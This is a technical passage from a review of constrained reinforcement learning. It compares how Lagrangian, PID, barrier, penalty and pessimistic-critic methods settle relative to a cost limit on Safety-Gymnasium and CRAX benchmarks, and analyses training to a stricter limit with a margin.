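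Their algorithm estimates how actions lead from state to state and then plans with optimistic value estimates. They prove that after T steps, with high probability, the total reward lost to learning and the total violation each grow roughly in proportion to √T. The average violation per step therefore shrinks roughly as 1/√T. No earlier algorithm with a practical running time had achieved this rate for such a broad class of never-ending tasks. The proof covers only problems with finitely many states and actions, and it assumes that the algorithm knows the reward function, the cost function and a lower bound on the slack that some policy can achieve.

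When the constraint is active, the algorithm does not keep average cost below the limit in the long run. If the correct multiplier is λ*, the penalty matches it when z is about λ*W/Λ. z then stops growing, so average cost equals the limit. With the paper's settings, this value of z is at most √T/2, which is consistent with the bound on total violation.

Yu and colleagues ran the algorithm ten times on a small problem, for 32,000 steps each time. Both the lost reward and the total violation grew more slowly than the number of steps. They also tested three earlier learning algorithms. For two of them, violation grew in proportion to the number of steps. The third, a primal-dual method, lost more reward and accumulated more violation than the new algorithm.

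## Final costs when the methods train to the same limit

Most of the final costs so far are hard to compare because they come from experiments with different tasks, limits or training lengths. Belouadah and colleagues trained twelve algorithms on the same nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks with the same limit of 25. All twelve use OmniSafe's code base and train for 10 million steps, divided into 500 epochs of 20 full episodes (20,000 steps) each.

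The table gives seven methods' average costs over the last 100 epochs. Each figure is an interquartile mean over five seeds, so it leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the values. EPO (exterior penalty policy optimization) penalises cost only above the limit.

| Task | Standard | PID | APPO | CSPO | IPO | C-TRPO | EPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goal | 22.0 | 25.1 | 24.3 | 23.7 | 27.5 | 24.8 | 24.6 |
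| Point, button | 24.1 | 24.0 | 25.2 | 24.4 | 28.6 | 28.9 | 24.3 |
| Car, goal | 26.8 | 24.6 | 25.0 | 24.0 | 27.1 | 28.3 | 25.2 |
| Ant | 24.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 | 24.5 | 26.6 | 18.0 | 13.9 |
| Humanoid | 25.5 | 26.4 | 25.3 | 18.0 | 30.4 | 15.9 | 13.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 24.6 | 24.2 | 23.1 | 15.5 | 23.8 | 15.3 | 10.9 |
| Hopper | 22.6 | 21.4 | 23.6 | 7.1 | 27.1 | 23.2 | 12.1 |
| Swimmer | 30.5 | 24.7 | 2.6 | 4.8 | 25.6 | 16.5 | 19.2 |

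The ninth task, the Car's button task, is weak evidence of where the methods' costs settle, because none of the methods trained with the cost limit really learned to press the buttons. The standard method, PID, CSPO, IPO, C-TRPO and EPO all earned between −1.4 and 1.1, while plain PPO earned 17.5 in OmniSafe's own benchmark. The six methods' costs ranged from 23.4 for CSPO to 34.8 for C-TRPO.

### Methods that add up past errors

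In theory, the standard method, PID, APPO and CSPO should all end at the cost limit of 25 when the constraint is active. Over the nine tasks, final costs averaged 25.1 for the standard method and 25.4 for PID. PID finished within one unit of the limit on six tasks and the standard method on five. The extra terms in the PID controller therefore did not create a margin below the limit.

APPO finished within two units of the limit on every task in the table except Swimmer. CSPO was just as close on the navigation tasks and the ant task, but finished well below the limit on the other four locomotion tasks. On Swimmer, CSPO earned a reward of 91 at a cost of 4.8, while the standard method earned 64 at a cost of 30.5. The confidence interval for CSPO's reward is wide, at ±56. The agents may have learned different ways of swimming, in which case CSPO's low cost came from its stroke and not from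 maintaining a margin below the limit.

### Speed limits and hazards

The methods differ most on the five locomotion tasks, which limit speed. Gu and colleagues describe the cost as 1 for each step above a speed threshold, so a limit of 25 lets a robot exceed the threshold in 2.5% of 1,000 steps. If the robot's speed is normally distributed, its average must be 1.96 standard deviations below the threshold for a cost of 25, and 2.29 below for a cost of 11, which EPO reached on HalfCheetah. Slowing down by a third of a standard deviation would therefore cut the cost from 25 to 11.

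This means that agents in these tasks lose little reward by staying further below the cost limit. On the ant, C-TRPO's cost was 18.0, compared with 24.3 for the standard method, but its reward was only 3% lower (3,043 compared with 3,134). For the same reason, the final cost is sensitive to small differences in training, so a gap of 10 between two methods may reflect only a slight difference in speed.

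C-TRPO finished well below the limit on four of the five locomotion tasks but above it on three of the four navigation tasks. A robot that has not yet learned to run stays under its speed limit, so C-TRPO can approach the limit from below, where its barrier works. In navigation, an untrained robot probably drives into hazards. The algorithm then depends on its recovery steps, which should bring cost down to 20 but apparently could not keep it there.

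IPO and CPO also tended to finish above the limit in navigation. On the Car's goal task, for example, their costs were 27.1 and 27.4. IPO, CPO and C-TRPO don't add up past errors, so their updates don't remove a constant error in the predicted cost. On the three navigation tasks in the table, the standard method, PID, APPO and CSPO each averaged between 24.0 and 24.8.

FOCOPS, which learns a multiplier while keeping each new policy close to the last, is an exception. Its final cost was about 31 on both goal tasks. Its multiplier had a learning rate of 0.01, compared with 0.035 for the standard method. Its violations on the Car's goal task lasted 40 epochs on average, and it may not have settled by the end of training.

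### Why IPO finished outside its barrier

IPO should leave slack, but it ended below 25 only on HalfCheetah. With noisy cost measurements and a small barrier parameter, OmniSafe's version acts like a switch between almost no penalty and a maximum penalty M, and dividing by 1 plus the penalty weakens the updates that use M. If the steps are small and the errors symmetric, average cost ends above the limit whenever the correct multiplier exceeds

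M / (M + 2)

This threshold is 0.33 for M = 1 and 0.83 for M = 10, and never reaches 1. The ant earns about 3,000 per episode, so its correct multiplier could easily be above the threshold, unless the code rescales rewards first. This explanation is weaker for the goal tasks, where the agents earn less than 30 per episode and the correct multiplier should be much smaller. An uncorrected error in the cost estimate is a more plausible explanation there.

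### EPO's unexpected slack

EPO maximises

J − (1/μ) [αg₊ + (1 − α)g₊²]

where g₊ is the excess over the limit, α is between 0 and 1, and μ shrinks during training. A separate network adjusts the penalty's shape, so that it is stronger for large violations and gentler near the limit. Inside the limit there is no penalty at all.

In the one-number example with α = 0.5, cost settles at 25.6 if μ is 2 and at exactly 25 if μ is below 0.91. Reducing cost below 25 does not improve the objective, yet EPO finished between 10.9 and 19.2 on the locomotion tasks. As μ shrinks, the penalty can become so strong that one violation pushes the policy far inside the limit, as happened with a very large fixed penalty in the example. This effect would be larger with speed limits, because a small change in speed causes a large change in cost. On the three navigation tasks in the table, EPO finished within one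 unit of 25.

This explanation is hard to check because Belouadah and colleagues list settings for the other methods but not for EPO. EPO's slack also came with lower reward, 10–12% below the standard method's on the ant and the humanoid.

### The same cost with much less reward

Two methods can reach the same cost with very different policies. PID matched or beat the standard method's reward on all five locomotion tasks, but its rewards on the navigation tasks were much lower.

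| Task | Reward: standard | PID | Cost: standard | PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goal | 21.8 | 6.4 | 22.0 | 25.1 |
| Car, goal | 27.7 | 6.2 | 26.8 | 24.6 |
| Point, button | 9.1 | 1.4 | 24.1 | 24.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,841 | 2,798 | 24.6 | 24.2 |
| Hopper | 607 | 1,579 | 22.6 | 21.4 |

The most likely cause is a set of gains that suited the locomotion tasks but not the navigation tasks, where a jumpy multiplier could have kept the robot from learning to reach goals. Belouadah and colleagues do not list the gains, so this is a guess. The PID method did better in the experiments with Simmer, where it earned 27.5 on Safety Gym's version of the Car's goal task.

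When an agent earns little reward, a cost near the limit may also have little to do with the penalty. IPO earned a reward of only 186 on Hopper, compared with 1,692 for CSPO. An episode normally ends when the Hopper falls, so IPO's cost of 27.1 may come from the robot lunging forward and falling over.

### Sauté in OmniSafe's own benchmark

Belouadah and colleagues tested neither CRPO nor Sauté. OmniSafe implements both, and its 2023 benchmark includes results for Sauté but not CRPO. Ji and colleagues used the same limit of 25 and 10 million training steps. The table compares the final costs they reported with those of the standard method in Belouadah and colleagues' newer study.

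| Task | Sauté PPO, 2023 | Standard PPO, 2023 | Standard PPO, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 16.8 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Humanoid | 17.1 | 5.9 | 25.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 16.2 | 3.4 | 24.6 |
| Hopper | 17.9 | 14.0 | 22.6 |
| Swimmer | 3.4 | 28.0 | 30.5 |
| Point, goal | 7.8 | 25.8 | 22.0 |
| Car, goal | 22.9 | 21.7 | 26.8 |

On four of the five locomotion tasks, Sauté finished with a cost of 16 to 18 and kept most of the reward. For the humanoid, its reward was 6,401, compared with 6,624 for the standard method. In navigation, it learned very little, with rewards of 2.0 on the Point robot's goal task and −0.65 on the Car's, compared with 18.5 and 27.0 for a standard Lagrangian version of TRPO. On the Car's button task, its average cost was 52, about twice the budget it is meant to enforce in every episode.

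More surprisingly, the standard method's final cost on HalfCheetah was 3.4 in the 2023 study and 24.6 in the 2026 study, although both used the same library and cost limit. This gap is larger than any between two methods on that task in the 2026 study. The 2026 agents also earned less reward on HalfCheetah, despite their higher cost. Different settings, code versions or ways of measuring final cost could all contribute to these differences. A low final cost in one study is therefore weak evidence that a method keeps the agent away from the limit.

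### CRPO and Sauté on new tasks

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) compared CRPO and Sauté with the standard method and PID at a single cost limit of 25. CRAX is a benchmark that simulates thousands of robots in parallel on a graphics processor, with eight tasks at three difficulty levels each. Some tasks resemble Safety-Gymnasium's, but most of those are harder than the originals, so the scores are not directly comparable. Tomilin and colleagues were not promoting a new algorithm. They trained each method with ten seeds for 500 million steps, 50 times as long as in the OmniSafe studies, and tested the final policies for 128 episodes. The table shows average costs at the easiest level.

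| Task | Plain PPO | Standard | PID | CRPO | Sauté |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goal | 100.4 | 24.9 | 24.9 | 24.8 | 94.0 |
| Point, push | 227.7 | 17.6 | 19.9 | 25.0 | 244.3 |
| Point, circle | 45.0 | 25.3 | 21.8 | 24.7 | 46.0 |
| Robot arm, reach | 84.8 | 23.9 | 23.4 | 21.3 | 6.2 |
| Humanoid, speed limit | 1,153.0 | 12.0 | 14.3 | 29.0 | 480.5 |
| Spider, legs off the ground | 59.5 | 9.6 | 12.4 | 6.7 | 49.8 |
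| Walker, hazards on path | 15.0 | 16.6 | 12.6 | 7.3 | 17.7 |
| Humanoid, low ceiling | 20.2 | 6.4 | 7.6 | 4.9 | 17.3 |

CRPO had a tolerance of zero, so its threshold was the limit. On the three Point tasks, its cost was within 1.3 of the limit of 25 at every difficulty level. This agrees with the theory and with CRPO's close tracking of the limit in Cartpole and Acrobot. It also makes it more likely that the large slack Fan and colleagues found for CRPO on a goal task came from their particular setup.

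Sauté mostly behaved like unconstrained PPO, probably because of its discount factor for costs. Sauté divides the remaining budget by this factor at every step. Tomilin and colleagues set the factor to 0.99, so an unused budget of 1 grows to about 150 after 500 steps. With a factor of 0.999, Sauté's cost on the Point goal task fell to 0.2, but its reward fell to −0.6. CRAX's sweep did not include the original factor of 1 that Sootla and colleagues used, so its results are a poor test of their version of Sauté. Still, Sauté also learned little in OmniSafe's navigation tasks, and its best navigation results come from a task with a single fixed hazard.

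The last two tasks in the table cannot show whether a method keeps an agent off the limit, because plain PPO stays within the limit of 25 without any penalty. They do show that an agent can end up well below the limit by accident. Tomilin and colleagues report that the standard method never exceeded the limit on the low-ceiling task. Its multiplier, which starts at zero, should therefore have stayed at zero, making the method equivalent to PPO. Yet it earned 2,793 at a cost of 6.4, while PPO earned 5,230 at a cost of 20.2. The difference probably comes from chance or from other details of the code.

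### Changing the gains

Tomilin and colleagues also varied each method's settings, which directly tests the claim that the gains do not affect the final cost. On the Point goal task, raising the standard method's multiplier rate from 3 to 30 changed the final cost only from 24.5 to 25.0. PID's final cost stayed between 24.4 and 25.1 as K_I varied from 0.001 to 0.1. It was also 25.1 with K_P at 10 or 30, but 28.3 with K_P at 1. Each result averages only three seeds, so the 28.3 may be noise.

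Reward depended much more on the settings of the underlying learning algorithm. On the push task, lowering PPO's clipping range from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the standard method's reward from 25 to 81, while cost stayed close to 25. A setting unrelated to safety can therefore affect how safe methods rank by reward.

### What a final average leaves out

Belouadah and colleagues treat any average above 25 as poor performance, and Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe only if its cost is below 25. A method that settles exactly at the limit will fail such a test about half the time because of noise. In CRAX, the standard method passed in 96% of the 24 task versions, PID in 79%, CRPO in 58% and Sauté in 25%. But PID exceeded the limit by 1.5 or less in all five of its failures, as did CRPO in seven of its ten. Sauté exceeded it by at least 10 in all 18 of its failures.

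An average cost of exactly 25 can also be an artefact of how episodes end. OmniSafe includes agents whose episodes stop once cost passes a set range, and Ji and colleagues note that this is why some of these agents have costs of exactly 25.00.

Averaging over 100 epochs hides swings as well. PID's final costs are mostly close to 25, but its average cost was above the limit in 108 to 148 epochs per run, depending on the task. Belouadah and colleagues give no such counts for IPO, C-TRPO or EPO, so it is unclear whether the slack in C-TRPO and EPO led to fewer violations. The standard method's result on Swimmer is also hard to explain, because it finished at 30.5 but exceeded the limit in only 28 epochs. If 30.5 is a plain average over the last 100 epochs, the cost in the epochs above the limit must have averaged at least about 45, even if all 28 fell in that period.

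CRAX shows that methods with similar final costs can exceed the limit by very different amounts during training. PID accumulated less violation during training than the standard method on every easiest-level task where either exceeded the limit. On the humanoid's speed-limit task, P3O's average excess over all of training was more than 25, although its final cost was 19.3. Unlike the quantiles in *Sauté RL*, these averages don't show how bad single episodes can be.

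The interquartile mean can also hide a bad run. If five runs finished at 20, 24, 25, 26 and 90, dropping the lowest and highest would give an average of 25, while the ordinary mean would be 37.

Researchers who test their own method also have more reason to tune it than to tune its rivals. Belouadah and colleagues chose CSPO's correction strength separately for navigation and locomotion. Gu and colleagues report that their own method, PCRPO, could ensure safety on the ant task in OmniSafe and that the standard method could not. In the other two OmniSafe studies, however, the standard method stayed within the limit on that task, with costs of 12.1 and 24.3.

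Five seeds also leave a lot of uncertainty. Tomilin and colleagues trained each method with 20 seeds on the easiest level and measured the 95% confidence interval for different numbers of seeds. On average, the interval was the mean plus or minus about 90% with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. On the push and reach tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

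## Training to a stricter limit than the one required

The direct way to gain slack is to train to a stricter limit. If the true limit is d and training uses d − κ, where κ is a margin in units of cost, cost should settle at d − κ and leave a slack of κ. This works with any of the methods so far. It also lets the designer set the slack, whereas a barrier's slack depends on a multiplier whose value isn't known in advance.

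### The price in reward

The margin costs reward whenever the limit binds. Let λ* be the correct multiplier at d and λ_κ the correct one at d − κ. When strong duality holds, no policy can raise J − λ*(J_C − d) above the best permitted reward at d. For a policy with a cost of at most d − κ, the second term adds at least λ*κ, so the policy's reward must be at least λ*κ below that best reward. The same argument at the stricter limit gives an upper bound:

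λ*κ ≤ reward given up ≤ λ_κ κ

For a small margin κ, the two multipliers are nearly equal, so the lost reward is about λ*κ. In the one-number example, moving the limit from 25 to 20 should reduce reward by between 0.55 × 5 = 2.75 and 0.6 × 5 = 3, and the actual reduction is 2.9. The next 5 units of margin reduce it by another 3.1. A designer can estimate the loss by training once at the true limit and multiplying the final λ by κ, unless the code rescales rewards.

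Wei, Liu and Ying (2021), in *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, bound the lost reward without using the multiplier. They mix the best policy permitted under the original limit with the policy that has the largest slack, ζ. Giving the second policy a weight of κ/ζ lowers cost to d − κ or less. When rewards are never negative, the mix loses at most a fraction κ/ζ of the original reward. In the example, x = 0 has a slack of 25, so a margin of 5 reduces reward by at most a fifth of 16.9, or 3.4. If the margin exceeds ζ, no policy can meet the stricter limit.

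### Choosing the margin

If the average cost must stay within d, the margin κ has to cover the error in the cost estimate. The average cost of the earlier 30-episode batches has a standard deviation of 5.5, so a margin of two standard deviations is 11, which lowers the reward in the example by 6.7. With four times as many episodes per batch, the margin would be half as large and the reward would fall by only 3.2. For a finished policy, 1,000 test episodes reduce the standard deviation to about 0.95, so a margin of 1.9 is enough.

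Training to a stricter limit can offset a constant error, which more data does not remove. In the comparison by Belouadah and colleagues, IPO's final cost was 2.1 to 3.6 above the limit on three navigation tasks. Lowering the limit by 4 during training would probably have kept the cost below the required limit, provided the error stayed the same.

If most single episodes must stay within d, the margin has to be larger because costs vary between episodes. If episode costs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5, a margin of 8.2 keeps 95% of them below 25. But a stricter limit on the average does not force the agent to reduce the spread. The earlier policy, whose episodes cost either 0 or 250, can meet a limit of 20 if 8% of its episodes cost 250 instead of 10%.

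Wachi and colleagues describe a cautious way to limit the probability that an episode contains any unsafe step, which is to limit the average number of unsafe steps per episode. The probability cannot exceed that average, so keeping the average at or below 0.05 guarantees that at least 95% of episodes have no unsafe steps. This is much stricter than necessary when unsafe steps come in clusters. If every visit to a hazard lasted 50 steps, an average of 2.5 would give the same guarantee.

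Another option is to constrain the bad episodes directly. Worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC) limits the average cost of the worst outcomes instead of the overall average. If the worst 10% of episodes must average at most 25, the policy whose episodes cost either 0 or 250 can have a 250-cost episode at most 1% of the time. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) uses WCSAC as a baseline in its experiments.

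### Smaller swings need a smaller margin

If cost must also stay within d during training, κ must be at least as large as the largest overshoot. The table shows the margin needed in the one-number example, starting from x = 0.

| K_P | K_I | Peak cost when trained to 25 | Training limit that keeps the peak at 25 | Margin κ | Reward given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 55.0 | None | – | – |
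| 0.01 | 0.01 | 45.2 | None | – | – |
| 0 | 0.1 | 38.9 | 6.5 | 18.5 | 11.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 29.3 | 20.4 | 4.6 | 2.6 |

In the first two rows, cost would peak at 44 and 29 even with a training limit of zero. In the last two, adding the proportional term cuts the necessary margin by three quarters and the resulting loss of reward by even more. Combining damping with a margin keeps cost within the limit throughout, with a moderate loss of reward. Damping alone would leave cost at 25, and a margin alone would either sacrifice too much reward or fail to keep cost within the limit.

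The designer has to know the size of the swings before choosing the margin, and a trial run to measure them may violate the limit. The designer could also reduce the margin as the swings get smaller, much as Simmer raises its budget during training.

### Guarantees of zero violation

Theoretical work uses the same margin to turn a small violation into none. Wei and colleagues' algorithm, Triple-Q, works on tabular problems and learns one table of values for reward and another for the constraint. Its third component is a running sum Z, which sets the multiplier. Written for a cost limit, the update is

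Z ← (Z + estimated average cost − (d − κ))₊

The algorithm applies it once every K^0.6 episodes, where K is the planned number of episodes. Adding up these updates gives

total violation ≤ −Kκ + K^0.6 × final Z + total error in the cost estimates

The margin earns a credit of κ in every episode, and the proof chooses κ large enough for the credit to outweigh the other two terms:

κ = 8√(SAH⁶ι³) / K^0.2

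Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, H is the number of steps per episode, and ι grows with the logarithm of K. Wei and colleagues prove that, for large enough K, total violation is zero or less, both on average and with high probability. The total reward lost grows as K^0.8, so halving the average loss per episode takes about 32 times as many episodes.

"Zero violation" here refers to the total across episodes, so cautious episodes can offset bad ones. In the one-number example, the standard method with a margin of 5 peaks at a cost of 53. But 12 units of time after cost first crosses the stricter limit of 20, the accumulated excess over the required limit of 25 is back to zero.

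The theorem also applies only after a very large number of episodes, more than 10⁴² for a problem with two states, two actions, two steps per episode and a largest slack of 1. In a grid world where the agent was allowed to hit obstacles at most six times on average, Triple-Q learned a good policy within the limit in about 20,000 episodes. For so few episodes, the formula gives a margin larger than any possible cost, so the experiment presumably used a smaller margin. A neural version of Triple-Q learned a safe policy for a Point robot with a cost limit of 15 in about 0.45 million steps, compared with 4.5 million for WCSAC.

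Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, need a much smaller margin. Their algorithm estimates how actions lead from state to state and trains to d − κ with

κ = ζε / (2H)

where ε is the reward that the designer is willing to lose per episode. If each step earns at most 1, the mixing argument limits the price of this margin to ε/2, which leaves the other half of ε for learning errors. With 1,000 steps, a limit of 25, a policy that achieves zero cost and ε = 10, the margin is only 0.125.

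Such a small margin works only if the cost estimates are accurate to within that margin. Liu, Li and Yang prove that the number of episodes needed grows as SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²), compared with SAH³/ε² if the policy may exceed the limit by ε. In this example, staying within the limit takes 1,600 times as many episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The higher rate matches a known lower bound, so a better algorithm could not avoid the extra data. The guarantee again covers only a policy drawn at random from those used in training. When small violations are acceptable, the algorithm trains to d + ε/2, which is above the true limit, as CRPO does with its tolerance.

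Stronger guarantees cover every policy that the agent runs. The OPLB-SP algorithm in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) combines optimistic estimates of reward with pessimistic estimates of cost, and falls back on a safe policy a small number of times. Every policy's expected cost stays within the limit, while the total reward lost over K episodes grows roughly as √K. In *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025), an agent that has to learn the limit from noisy data trains to a pessimistic estimate of it.

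### Pessimistic cost estimates in deep learning

Wu and colleagues brought this idea to neural networks with conservative augmented Lagrangian (CAL), which builds on soft actor-critic. A policy that minimises a noisy cost estimate tends to favour actions whose cost the critic has underestimated. In their tests, a standard Lagrangian version of soft actor-critic severely underestimated cost and often broke the limit. CAL trains four to six cost critics that differ only in their starting weights, and replaces the predicted cost with

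mean prediction + k × standard deviation of the predictions

The method holds the critics' mean cost prediction plus a margin κ at the limit d, which is the same as holding the mean prediction at d − κ. The margin is k times the critics' disagreement, with k set to 0.5 on all tasks but one. It is therefore large when the critics have little data and shrinks as they learn.

CAL also uses the quadratic penalty of an augmented Lagrangian, and Wu and colleagues argue that the penalty and the pessimistic estimate work better together. The penalty damps the swings, so the agent collects more data near one policy and the critics' estimates there become more alike. On Hopper and a harder button task for the Point robot, the differences between these estimates fell towards zero and episode costs moved closer to the limit. Adding the penalty also led to fewer violations than using a pessimistic estimate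 alone, even one with a much larger k.

When k was zero, violations rose considerably, and the agent never learned a policy within the limit on two button tasks. Setting k too high limited reward. Cost oscillated severely without the quadratic penalty.

Wu and colleagues also tested CAL on a live advertising platform, where the policy changed only once a week and had to meet each advertiser's target return. In the third and fourth weeks of the four-week test, CAL missed 18.2% and 17.3% of the targets, while four other methods missed between 19.5% and 23.1%. CAL brought in more than twice the payments of the next best method.

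CAL's slack is meant to be temporary. Once the critics agree, κ is close to zero and cost should settle at d, so a designer who wants lasting slack would still have to lower d. Disagreement between the critics also can't reveal errors they all share. On the Point robot's button task, where costs are rare, the pessimistic estimate did not exceed the true cost early in training.

### Whether cost follows the limit

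Training to a stricter limit is useful only if it lowers the agent's cost. Belouadah and colleagues trained CSPO on the Point robot's goal task with several cost limits. They report that it adapted to stricter limits, with reward growing steadily and cost returning quickly to the limit after violations. But they show learning curves without listing a final cost for each limit, and they tested only one method on one task. Cost also followed the limit in Stooke and colleagues' runs with the Doggo robot, which used four limits from 50 to 200.

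Training to a stricter limit might make no difference on tasks where cost already ends far below the required limit. On Hopper, CSPO finished at a cost of 7.1 when trained to a limit of 25, which is already well below a stricter limit of 20.

### The agent still presses against a boundary

One objection is that a margin only moves the boundary. With a training limit of 20, the agent still gains reward by incurring more cost, and its incentive to do so is slightly stronger, because the multiplier in the example rises from 0.55 to 0.6. About half of all batches will also average a cost above 20.

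However, the margin was meant to leave slack below the true limit of 25, so exceeding the stricter limit of 20 does no harm in itself. With the same batch error of 5.5, only about 18% of batch averages exceed 25 when the true average is 20. The objection is stronger when conditions change after training, because the agent has learned to use all the cost it was allowed, and a fixed margin κ covers only errors of the size the designer expected.

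A margin in measured cost also gives no protection against harms that the cost function leaves out, and it can even increase them. Suppose the agent in the example has a second activity, y, whose harm nobody measures, and its reward is

8(x + y) − (x + y)²/2 − y²/2

The limit holds x at 2.5, and the agent chooses y = 2.75. Tightening the limit to 20 lowers x to 2 but raises y to 3, because the agent makes up for some of the reward it lost. Increasing κ further would make this worse, so the designer has to add the missing harm to the cost function.
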